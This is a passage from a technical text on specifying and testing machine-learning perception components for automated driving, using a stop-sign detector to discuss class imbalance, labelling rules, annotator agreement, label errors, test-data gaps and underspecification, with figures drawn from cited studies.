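One reply is to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

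minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

They tested this on photographs of celebrities in which few blonde people are men and on pictures of birds in which few waterbirds appear on land. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Training | Celebrities: average | Celebrities: worst group | Birds: average | Birds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, full training | 94.8% | 41.1% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
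| Worst-group loss, full training | 94.7% | 41.1% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With full training, the new loss made no difference on the celebrity dataset, as Byrd and Lipton's result would suggest, though it helped on the bird dataset. Stopping training early with the new loss more than doubled the worst group's accuracy on the celebrity dataset and lowered average accuracy by about three points. Stopping early without the new loss lowered the worst group's accuracy further, so the method needs both parts. A strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well as early stopping on these two datasets, but not on a third dataset, which contained sentences.

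The method protects only groups that developers defined and labelled, so if the written conditions omit snow, the loss has no group for snow either.

Another way to correct for unequal class frequencies is to make the adjustment inside the logarithm of the loss. A classifier calculates a score for each class, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit during training. If speed-limit signs are ten times as common as stop signs, this raises their logit by ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to that of stop signs. The network therefore has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. After training, the classifier is used without the added term.

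On four image datasets with many rare classes, the method lowered the average of the classes' error rates by four to six percentage points. On iNaturalist, a large collection of animal and plant photographs, the error fell from 38.7% to 33.6%. Adjusting the logits of a network that had already been trained in the ordinary way gave 34.0%, so a team may not need to retrain. Menon and colleagues warn against combining the two methods, which would correct for class frequency twice.

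Logit adjustment corrects for class frequency. Menon and colleagues mention that it could also account for some errors being worse than others, but they did not test this. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that it assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, which is doubtful for a class with only a few examples. It can also overcorrect. When *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with sampling that favours rare classes, accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common ones fell from 62.4% to 48.7%. In a vehicle, some of the new errors could be speed limit signs mistaken for stop signs.

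Developers can also discard examples of the common classes. Byrd and Lipton found that this changed a network's predictions, unlike weighting, and the theory in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) predicts that it lowers the error for the worst-performing class. However, the network can't learn from the discarded images. Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a trained network, which *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies. The last layer has too few parameters to fit every example, so weighting still affects the predictions.

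The objection therefore applies only to some networks, and a team can check whether it applies to theirs by testing the network on its training images. If the BSI detector still misses half-hidden signs in those images, a larger weight may help. If it finds all of them and fails only on new images, a larger weight will probably change nothing, so the team needs more varied images, earlier stopping or another of these methods.

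### One loss from camera to path

Some driving models have no separate sign detector. Developers train one network end to end, from camera images to a planned path, and a typical loss has the form

L = L(planning) + λ · L(perception)

The planning term measures how far the planned path differs from a human driver's, and the perception term covers tasks such as detecting objects. The developers choose λ, which sets how much perception may worsen for a given improvement in planning.

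This loss is closer to the safety requirement in one respect, because overlooking a sign on a side street does not alter the path and so adds nothing to the planning term. But the frequency of stop signs matters as much as before. Suppose a vehicle averages 30 miles an hour and meets ten stop signs in 1,000 miles, with each approach lasting six seconds. The approaches take up one minute in about 33 hours, or 0.05% of the driving, so they receive 0.05% of the weight in an average over all frames.

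Distance from the human path is also a poor measure of danger. An error of half a metre towards the verge adds as much to the loss as the same error towards oncoming traffic. If the recorded drivers often rolled through stop signs, the model with the lowest loss also rolls through them. If another car was usually braking ahead of the recorded drivers, the model can reduce its loss by braking when that car brakes and ignoring the sign, but it then fails to stop when the road ahead is empty.

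A perception term with enough weight in the loss can make the network output detections of the sign, which engineers can check frame by frame. Without that term, the network may output no detections to compare with the 95% requirement, and engineers would have to test whether the vehicle stops on each approach to the sign.

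## Unclear or incomplete labelling rules

A loss function compares the model's output with a label and treats the label as correct. If the label is wrong, training moves the model towards the wrong answer, and a test with similarly wrong labels counts that answer as right.

Annotators work from the labelling specification, which is the list of classes and the written rules for assigning them and drawing boxes. The rules may not cover a case, or their wording may allow two readings. The class list may combine objects that the vehicle needs to tell apart. An annotator may also break a clear rule. Better training helps with this last problem, but the team has to change the specification to fix the others.

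### Posters, pushed bicycles and riders

Street cameras record many figures that are not people, such as faces on posters and mannequins in shop windows. A rule to label every person does not cover them, so each annotator has to decide whether to label them. Some dataset developers have closed this gap in different ways. Under the rules printed in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), annotators leave such figures unlabelled. For *CityPersons* (2017), annotators searched each image for them and marked them as ignore regions. *MOTChallenge* (2020) classes them as distractors, so a detector neither gains nor loses points for reporting them.

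Whether labellers leave a poster of a person unlabelled or mark it as an ignore region affects what a detector learns. An unlabelled poster counts as background, so the loss rises whenever the detector reports a person there, and the detector learns to reject posters. If labellers mark posters as ignore regions and the developers leave those regions out of the loss, the detector isn't trained to accept or reject them. It may then report a life-size figure on the back of a bus as a pedestrian, and a test that also ignores posters will not reveal the error. A written rule does not guarantee correct labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, shows images in which the labels class posters, reflections on cars and passengers behind bus windows as distant groups of people.

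Defining a cyclist as "a person with a bicycle" is ambiguous. One annotator will label someone pushing a bicycle a cyclist, another will label them a pedestrian, and both can defend their choice. Under the more detailed rules in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, only a person riding a bicycle is a cyclist, and the box around a pedestrian pushing one excludes the bicycle. The same rules include a kick scooter in its rider's box and class the rider as a pedestrian. Annotators still have to guess how to label someone with one foot on a pedal.

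Coarse classes cause a different problem, because annotators can apply them easily and still produce labels that are useless for the vehicle's purpose. The survey describes LLVIP, a set of evening street images in which riders, passengers and people squatting on the pavement all belong to the class "person". *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) and *TJU-DHD* (2020) use different class boundaries.

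| Dataset | Label for a person riding a bicycle |
|---|---|
| LLVIP | "Person", like everyone else |
| *MOTChallenge* | Target, together with pedestrians |
| *CityPersons* | Rider, together with motorcyclists |
| *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* | Rider, with one of six types of vehicle |
| *TJU-DHD*, pedestrian version | Ignore region |

A detector trained only on LLVIP cannot signal to the vehicle whether a person is moving at walking or cycling speed, however many images it is trained on. Pooling all five datasets without converting them to a common labelling rule would train the detector on contradictory labels.

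### One class for all wildlife

The BSI team deliberately makes its class list coarser. In Hawkins's example, the team merges the rare wildlife warning signs into one class to balance its data, so the detector can then report only "wildlife". The merger also makes the test easier, so the score can rise even if the detector recognises the signs no better. A detector that finds every such sign but guesses between two animals is right half the time before the merger and always right after it.

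The lost distinction doesn't matter if the decision component slows the vehicle in the same way for every wildlife warning. But if engineers later want the vehicle to slow down more for deer than for toads, the detector can't distinguish the two signs. Merging speed-limit signs in this way would make no sense, because the detector would report that there was a limit but not what it was.

The merger also does not meet data requirement 4 as written, because the team has only changed what counts as one sign. The team could at least keep the annotators' original labels and merge them only for training, so that a later team can undo the merger.

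### Half a stop sign

Data requirement 3 of the BSI detector is that each box must contain the whole sign, "irrespective of any obscuration". If a branch hides the left half of a stop sign and an annotator draws the box around only the right half, the label breaks a clear rule. With the sign and camera assumed earlier (0.75 metres wide, focal length 1,000 pixels), a sign 40 metres away is 18.8 pixels wide. Its visible half is 9.4 pixels wide, the same as a whole sign at 80 metres. If a detector learned to draw such boxes, a vehicle that estimated distance from box width would place the sign twice as far away as it is. The intersection over union of the half box and the full box is exactly 0.5, so a test with the common minimum of 0.5 could count the half box as correct.

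The requirement is itself incomplete because it does not specify a tight box, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* has a better rule, which requires tight boxes around the complete object, accurate to within two pixels on each side. But even that tolerance is too large for distant signs. For a sign 80 metres away, it would allow any width from 5.4 to 13.4 pixels, which corresponds to distances from 139 to 56 metres.

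Annotators can infer the hidden part of a stop sign fairly reliably because they know its shape, but the hidden part of a person is harder to infer. For *CrowdHuman* (2018), annotators had to imagine the hidden part of each person and draw a full box, then a second box around the visible part. *CityPersons* derives the box for a pedestrian or rider from a line between the top of the head and the feet, and sets the width to 0.41 times the height. Drawing two boxes per sign would cost more, but it would also let the BSI team estimate how much of each sign is hidden, which the team needs for machine-learning requirement 2.

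Hawkins has the team train its annotators on partly hidden signs and check a random sample of boxes. A random sample is a weak check on rare cases. If 2% of signs are half hidden and annotators draw a third of those wrongly, a random sample of 300 boxes will contain two of these mistakes on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. If the team sampled 300 half-hidden signs instead, the sample would contain about 100 mistakes.

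### Random errors and learned conventions

Not all wrong labels do the same damage. Suppose that annotators accidentally label a share ε of stop signs as no-entry signs, and that these slips have nothing to do with what the image shows. For a typical stop sign, the average loss is then

−(1 − ε) · ln p − ε · ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to "stop sign". This is smallest at p = 1 − ε. With 10% of the labels wrong, the model learns to give stop signs a probability of 0.9, and "stop sign" is still its first choice. The errors have made it less confident but have not changed its answer.

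Now suppose that the annotators label every clear stop sign correctly but label every half-hidden one as "other sign". If half-hidden signs are 5% of the total, 5% of the labels are wrong, half as many as before. But the wrong labels now correlate with a visible feature of the image, so the model learns the pattern and will misclassify practically every half-hidden stop sign. More images labelled in the same way will only increase its confidence in the wrong label.

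Random errors can still cause harm. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels, and a low decision threshold makes even small errors matter. If annotators accidentally label 2% of no-entry signs as stop signs, the model learns to give each no-entry sign a 2% probability of being a stop sign. A vehicle that brakes at any probability above 1%, the threshold calculated earlier for serious misses, would then brake at every no-entry sign.

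Errors in bounding boxes often go in one direction, so they don't cancel out. For example, if annotators box only the visible half in 20% of cases where a sign at 40 metres is half hidden, and the full width in the rest, a model trained with a squared-error loss learns the average width, 16.9 pixels, which makes the sign seem 44 metres away. A model trained with an absolute-error loss learns the median, which is the correct full width.

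Abrecht and colleagues say that a little label noise may help a network to generalise, but they also warn that poor labels can introduce systematic errors. The evidence suggests that the second outcome is more common.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag examples with doubtful-looking labels and, for most of the datasets, showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches.

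The estimated label error rate for ImageNet was 5.8%, but the true rate is probably much higher. Experts who spent 67 seconds on each image, rather than the five seconds crowdworkers spent, found problems with 16% of the labels that the program had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that nearly 20% of these ImageNet labels are wrong. They describe most of the errors as systematic, as when annotators confuse two similar animals.

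They then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet examples for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last place to first. One explanation is that larger models are better at learning the annotators' habits, including their systematic mistakes. Another is that researchers have spent years choosing designs that score well on the original labels.

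The reversal may be smaller than it looks. Northcutt and colleagues used the network ResNet-50 to flag suspect ImageNet labels, so the corrected examples are ones where that network had disagreed with the original label. This favours ResNet-50 and probably its relatives, such as ResNet-18. On the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of correctable errors rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

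Still, the BSI team selects its detector from many candidates by their scores on internal test data, which the same annotators presumably label. If the annotators habitually mark only the visible half of a sign, the selection favours the candidate that best reproduces this pattern.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

To find unclear rules, a team can have two annotators label the same images independently. The share of images on which they agree is easy to calculate but misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

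κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each annotator answered at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose that two annotators have to decide for 100 pedestrians whether each is relevant to the vehicle.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant |
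|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 5 | 5 |
| A: not relevant | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 pedestrians. But each answers "not relevant" 90% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The problem is also visible in the table, where the annotators agree on only five of the 15 pedestrians that at least one of them considered relevant. If both answers had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

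A low kappa can come from unclear rules or careless annotators, so someone has to look at the disputed images to find out which. Labels can also be wrong when kappa is high. If the class list has no entry for scooter riders and both annotators label all of them as pedestrians, kappa can still be 1. Classes that are too coarse tend to raise kappa because annotators have fewer distinctions to disagree about.

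### Pictures, text and reviewers

The best experimental evidence on labelling rules comes from a study of surgical images. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline instruments in 14,040 images from keyhole operations. Of the annotators, 156 worked for four annotation companies and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each received instructions as a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or a longer text with pictures.

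The longer text alone made no significant difference. With pictures, the odds of a severe error, meaning an outline that missed the instrument completely, were 0.37 times those with the short text. The pictures helped mainly on difficult images, such as badly lit ones, and did not significantly improve the outlines once annotators had found an instrument. The choice of annotator had a larger effect, with company staff having 0.09 times the odds of a severe error that crowdworkers had.

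*Quality Assured*, a later paper by Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), describes three versions of labelling instructions with the same names, containing 168, 446 and 961 words. If these are the same instructions, the version with pictures also had twice as much text as the one without, and it illustrated rare cases, so the pictures alone may not explain the benefit.

The 2024 paper also tests the usual alternative to better rules, which is to have reviewers at the annotation company correct the labels before delivery. With the longer instructions, this review left the median score for overlap with the correct outline unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions had a larger effect. A likely reason is that reviewers work from the same rules as annotators, so a gap in the rules affects both.

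All of this concerns one kind of object in one kind of image, and road scenes contain many other kinds of object. But the BSI rule on hidden signs is easy to explain with pictures, and adding a few examples with the correct box drawn in would take very little work.

### What the car industry reports

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 recurring types of annotation error, derived from interviews with 20 experts from companies and research institutes in Europe, including a car manufacturer and several suppliers.

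Several of the examples involve the specification rather than the annotators. One project used a class list from the United States that did not include trams. In another, nobody had defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. Manufacturers' requirements pass through several companies and may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. A perception expert at an annotation company spoke of clients who want "pixel-perfect accuracy like a 10-pixel margin", a margin wider than the BSI stop sign at 80 metres.

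More detailed rules do not always solve the problem. The same expert argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) quotes another participant who considers it contradictory to demand guidelines that are both concise and complete. Participants also disagreed about whether clear rules are possible, as one of them regards images as inherently ambiguous. Vague definitions can leave annotators unsure whether, for example, a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

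Rules also change during a project, when annotators meet unforeseen cases. Unless the team corrects the older labels, the dataset then contains labels that follow different versions of the rules. One participant therefore wanted a record of which version each batch of images followed. Cost also limits checking, and one team reduced its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%.

The two papers list the same participants, so they do not independently confirm each other. The interviews show which problems experts remember, but do not measure how often these problems occur or how many detection errors they cause. Saeeda and colleagues also removed any problem that came up three times or fewer, which could have excluded rare but dangerous ones. They equate a kappa of 0.8 between their two coders with 80% agreement. This is nearly right for their study because it used dozens of codes, which made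 chance agreement low, but with two equally common answers, 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.6.

An interviewee in *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) noted that a requirement for images to contain a road does not specify what kind of road. According to *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), choosing clear measures of annotation quality that manufacturers and suppliers could agree on is an unsolved problem.

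### An accurate label for the wrong thing

Labels can also be accurate and consistent but record something other than what the developers want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs as a substitute for the patient's need.

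Costs are easy to obtain from accounts, and sick people usually cost more than healthy ones. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less money on them. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the labels against the accounts would not have revealed the disparity, because the costs could all be correct.

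The BSI detector has a milder version of the problem. Safety requirement 1 concerns stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, but the labels record only each sign's type and bounding box. A stop sign that faces a side road therefore gets the same label as one that faces the vehicle. Hawkins mentions a related danger, that a vehicle might brake abruptly on a motorway because it mislocates a sign meant only for vehicles leaving the motorway. The team can reasonably leave a later component to decide which signs apply, but a written requirement then has to assign that task. Otherwise, a detector with perfect scores could still make the vehicle stop for signs that don't apply to it.

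### When annotators disagree

Teams usually settle disagreements by majority vote or by asking a supervisor, and keep one label. This discards information. Suppose that three of five annotators label a distant figure as a pedestrian and two as a cyclist. If the team keeps only "pedestrian", the loss is −ln p, and training pushes the probability p of "pedestrian" towards 1. If it keeps the shares, the loss is

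−0.6 · ln p − 0.4 · ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6. The vehicle can then allow for the possibility that the figure will move at the speed of a bicycle.

Northcutt and colleagues' results show how often a single label is inadequate. Of the 2,916 wrong labels that the crowdworkers confirmed in ImageNet, only 1,428 had a replacement that a majority agreed on. In 597 cases the majority thought both the original label and the suggested alternative applied, in 293 it thought neither did, and in 598 there was no majority. Even the experts initially agreed on only 77% of the images they reviewed. *Quality Assured* cites earlier work in which developers improved a model by including the annotators' agreement in its training.

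The main objection is that annotators do not always disagree because the scene is ambiguous. About 20% of the images that Rädsch and colleagues received from crowdworkers were spam, meaning deliberately poor work done for the payment. If annotators disagree about a construction worker in a clear photograph, the cause is the rule. A model trained on their votes would learn to be uncertain about construction workers, when the team could have decided the question. Showing the annotators a larger image or a later frame helps to distinguish an ambiguous image from an unclear rule. If they then agree, the first image was ambiguous and the vote shares are worth keeping. If they still disagree, the team should rewrite the rule.

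Five labels per image are also expensive, so a team might collect extra labels only where the first two annotators disagree. The team still has to decide which answers count as correct in the acceptance test.

Labelling rules need to cover objects that annotators cannot identify with confidence. Under the rules in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, annotators leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. Training then treats a possible person as background, which is a more dangerous mistake than treating background as a person. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, annotators put such objects in ignore regions. If developers leave these regions out of the loss, the detector at least does not learn to treat the objects in them as background.

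### Labels from large models

Large pretrained models can now suggest labels, so annotators only have to check them. This saves work, but the suggestions follow the conventions of the model's training data. A model trained on LLVIP would label every cyclist as a "person", and one trained on boxes around visible parts would break the BSI rule at every half-hidden sign. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* tries to make automatic labels follow a project's own written rules by having several AI agents refine the labels.

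Human checks remove only some of the errors. A researcher whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed described annotators who trusted the labelling tool too much and "rubber-stamped" its labels. Another participant suggested that people should refine labels from large models. According to *RE for AI in Practice*, this works only with clear guidelines, validation steps and confidence thresholds. Abrecht and colleagues include automatically generated labels in their warning about label quality. These are experts' judgements, and they do not measure how many errors get through.

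If a tool misses 30% of half-hidden signs and annotators add a third of those, 20% of half-hidden signs still have no label. These omissions are systematic because the tool misses the signs that are hardest for it to detect. The new detector learns to treat similar signs as background, and if the same tool helped to label the test data, the test counts many of the new detector's misses as correct.

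Automatic labelling also makes gaps in a rule harder to notice. When two people read a rule differently, their disagreement exposes the gap. A single model applies one reading to every image, so its labels are consistent even where the rule is unclear. To find these gaps, a team can have people label a sample of images, including plenty of half-hidden signs, without seeing the model's suggestions, and then compare their labels with the model's.

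## Validation and test data that share the gap

Developers often collect one pool of images and split it at random into training, validation and test data. If the pool has no images of snow, neither will any of the three sets. The model then isn't trained on snow, but this doesn't lower its validation or test scores.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, demonstrated this with a stop-sign recogniser. On images from GTSRB, the German collection described earlier, it missed 3.33% of stop signs. The test images contained no snow, and when they added it artificially, the miss rate rose to 32.6%. They do not specify how heavy the snow was, and heavy enough artificial snow would hide a sign from anybody, so 32.6% does not predict the miss rate on snowy roads. But a team with only the 3.33% figure would have had no reason to investigate snow.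 The BSI detector's list of conditions also omits snow.

Their second example was a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from trains. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of listed labels, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Pairwise coverage was high only because it left out unlisted conditions such as fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the average overlap between the network's output and the correct answer fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

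### Choosing the wrong model and accepting a bad one

A gap in the validation data causes a different problem from a gap in the test data. Suppose 10% of frames on the road are foggy and a team has two candidate detectors. Detector A finds stop signs in 98% of clear frames and 50% of foggy ones, and detector B finds them in 96% and 90%. On the road, A would succeed in 93.2% of frames and B in 95.4%, so only B meets the required 95%. The team picks the candidate with the higher validation score and then tests it.

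| | Test data include fog | Test data lack fog |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data include fog | B chosen, passes with 95.4% | B chosen, passes with 96% |
| Validation data lack fog | A chosen, fails with 93.2% | A chosen, passes with 98% |

A gap in the validation data makes the team choose the wrong model. If the test data include fog, the team discovers the mistake and mostly loses time, although it may wrongly conclude that no detector can meet the requirement when it already has one that does. A gap in the test data lets a bad model pass. Even if the team has chosen detector B, a test without fog would miss any damage done to B after selection, such as by compressing it to fit the vehicle's computer.

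### Leakage and repeated testing

Test data can also be too similar to the training data. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so a random 20% test split puts about 24 of them in the training set and six in the test set. The network can then score well by recognising individual signs and their backgrounds. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class but does not say whether all images of one sign are kept in the same set.

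Medical researchers have the same problem with scans. *More slices, less truth* reports that published image classifiers usually exceed 95% accuracy when their developers split the images at random, but reach only 60 to 90% when training and test images come from different patients. These figures come from different tasks, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of leakage. Removing duplicate files isn't enough to prevent leakage. In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, the researchers removed exact copies, but this could not detect neighbouring slices of the same scan, and the dataset had no patient identifiers. Their model made no errors in the test, which they treat as a reason for caution.

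Splitting by patient or by sign does not help if the whole pool contains the same misleading clue. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a pool of eye photographs in which almost all images of diabetic retinopathy were 1,024 pixels wide and almost all the others were 512. Width alone could distinguish retinopathy from the other classes in 11,221 of 11,223 images. Using traces of an image's origin would raise a network's score on a random test set from this pool.

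A sound test set loses its value if developers keep using it. Suppose a detector finds 88.5% of signs, the pass mark is 90%, and the test has 1,000 independent images. The detector has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the team retrains it 20 times without any real improvement, and the results are independent, it has more than a 75% chance of passing at least once. Retrained models share many of their mistakes, so the true chance is lower, but it still grows with every attempt.

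### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The team can then claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate below |
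|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A vehicle that meets ten stop signs per 1,000 miles, as assumed earlier, would have to drive 30 million miles to meet 300,000. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one failure give a bound of about 1.6% instead of 1%.

Frames from one approach to a sign are not independent trials, because misses cluster. With m frames of each sign and a correlation of ρ between the misses in any two of them, n frames provide roughly as much information as

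n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 clean frames, 30 of each of ten signs. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 19 frames, and the bound rises from 1% to about 15%. If the detector always finds or misses a sign in all its frames, only the ten signs count and the bound is 26%. In that case even 300,000 clean frames show only 10,000 signs, which supports a rate of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

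The trials must also match the operational design domain (ODD). If a share q of real inputs comes from conditions that the test omits, the detector could fail on all of them, so the most the team can claim is

p ≤ (1 − q) · 3/n + q

If snow makes up 2% of driving and the test has no snow, clean trials cannot bring the upper limit on the overall miss rate below 2%, however many are run. Including a little snow helps only slightly, because a representative sample of 300 approaches would contain about six in snow, and six successes are compatible with a miss rate of 39% in those conditions.

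Burton wants test inputs to represent the ODD and also to reveal failures. A test set with many difficult images helps reveal failures but overstates the failure rate on the road. The team can correct for this by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. If a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in snow, a test with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 10.5%, but if only 2% of signs on the road are encountered in snow, the rate there is about 1.4%. These weights are estimates, and Burton concludes that measured failure rates alone will usually not be enough to show that a system is acceptably safe.

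### Subgroups hidden in medical scores

A test set can contain every important type of case and still fail to reveal a model's weakness on one of them if nobody has labelled the types. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and the average score depends mostly on the common ones.

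They looked for such subgroups in three ways. In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups beforehand and labels them in the test data. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. In the third method, an algorithm groups similar images. Schema completion misses any subgroup the expert leaves off the list, and error auditing may miss rare ones.

The table shows the weakest subgroups found. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model detects. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

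| Task | Measure | All cases | Weak subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Subtle fractures: 90.0% |
| Hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Cervical fractures: 91.1% |
| Abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | Degenerative disease: 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | No chest drain: 0.77 |

Only 38 of the 643 hip fractures were subtle. Even if the model had missed them all, it would still have found about 93% of the fractures. The 90.0% figure is imprecise because there were so few cases, though the difference from the overall rate was statistically significant.

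The collapsed lungs are the most serious example. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain into the chest, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The AUC for these cases was 0.94, probably because the model had learned to recognise drains. (The figures are not quite consistent. If all three used the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be about 0.91.) A hospital that bought the system for its overall score would get worse performance on patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis and can die if untreated. The overall score did not reveal this problem because the test data had the same excess of drains as the training data.

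In 2022, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advised developers to evaluate each relevant subgroup separately, and described such results as important for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Separate scores can still mislead if subgroups overlap, so *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusted for breast density, race and age together. After this adjustment, distorted tissue structure still raised the risk of a missed abnormality, but neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses.

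Developers can compare only subgroups that somebody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medically important failures do not always match the available records, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of weaknesses that depend on properties of the image signal. For the BSI detector, a record of fog levels would help developers find a weakness in fog, but not one that depends on faded paint.

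### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many models that score about the same on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure then has no basis for selecting the ones that will work in deployment.

They first illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person is infectious. The rate is 0.1 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 5 and with β = 0.2 and D = 10, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs. But at the peak, about 6% of the population would be infectious with the first pair and 15% with the second.

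D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting values. They checked that the models had nearly equal test scores, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular requirement. One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives their average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

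| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A standard deviation of 2.4 points means that the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images, compared with half a point on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. Still, the differences between copies are small compared with the average drop of 56 points on pixelated images, so most of that failure is common to all copies of ResNet-50. D'Amour and colleagues argue, however, that their method underestimates underspecification, because developers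 make many other arbitrary choices, such as the size of each training step.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports similar effects in medical models. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for models that classify skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but in most cases chance could explain the difference.

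A stress-test result therefore applies to one trained model and may not hold for another model trained the same way. If the BSI team retrains its detector, even on the same images, it has to repeat the tests in fog. D'Amour and colleagues also argue that developers can often add a requirement without lowering the ordinary score. For instance, a model that predicted kidney injury relied partly on the time of day when hospitals took blood tests, but a version without the time stamps predicted equally well on the standard test.

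### Underspecification and insufficiency of specification

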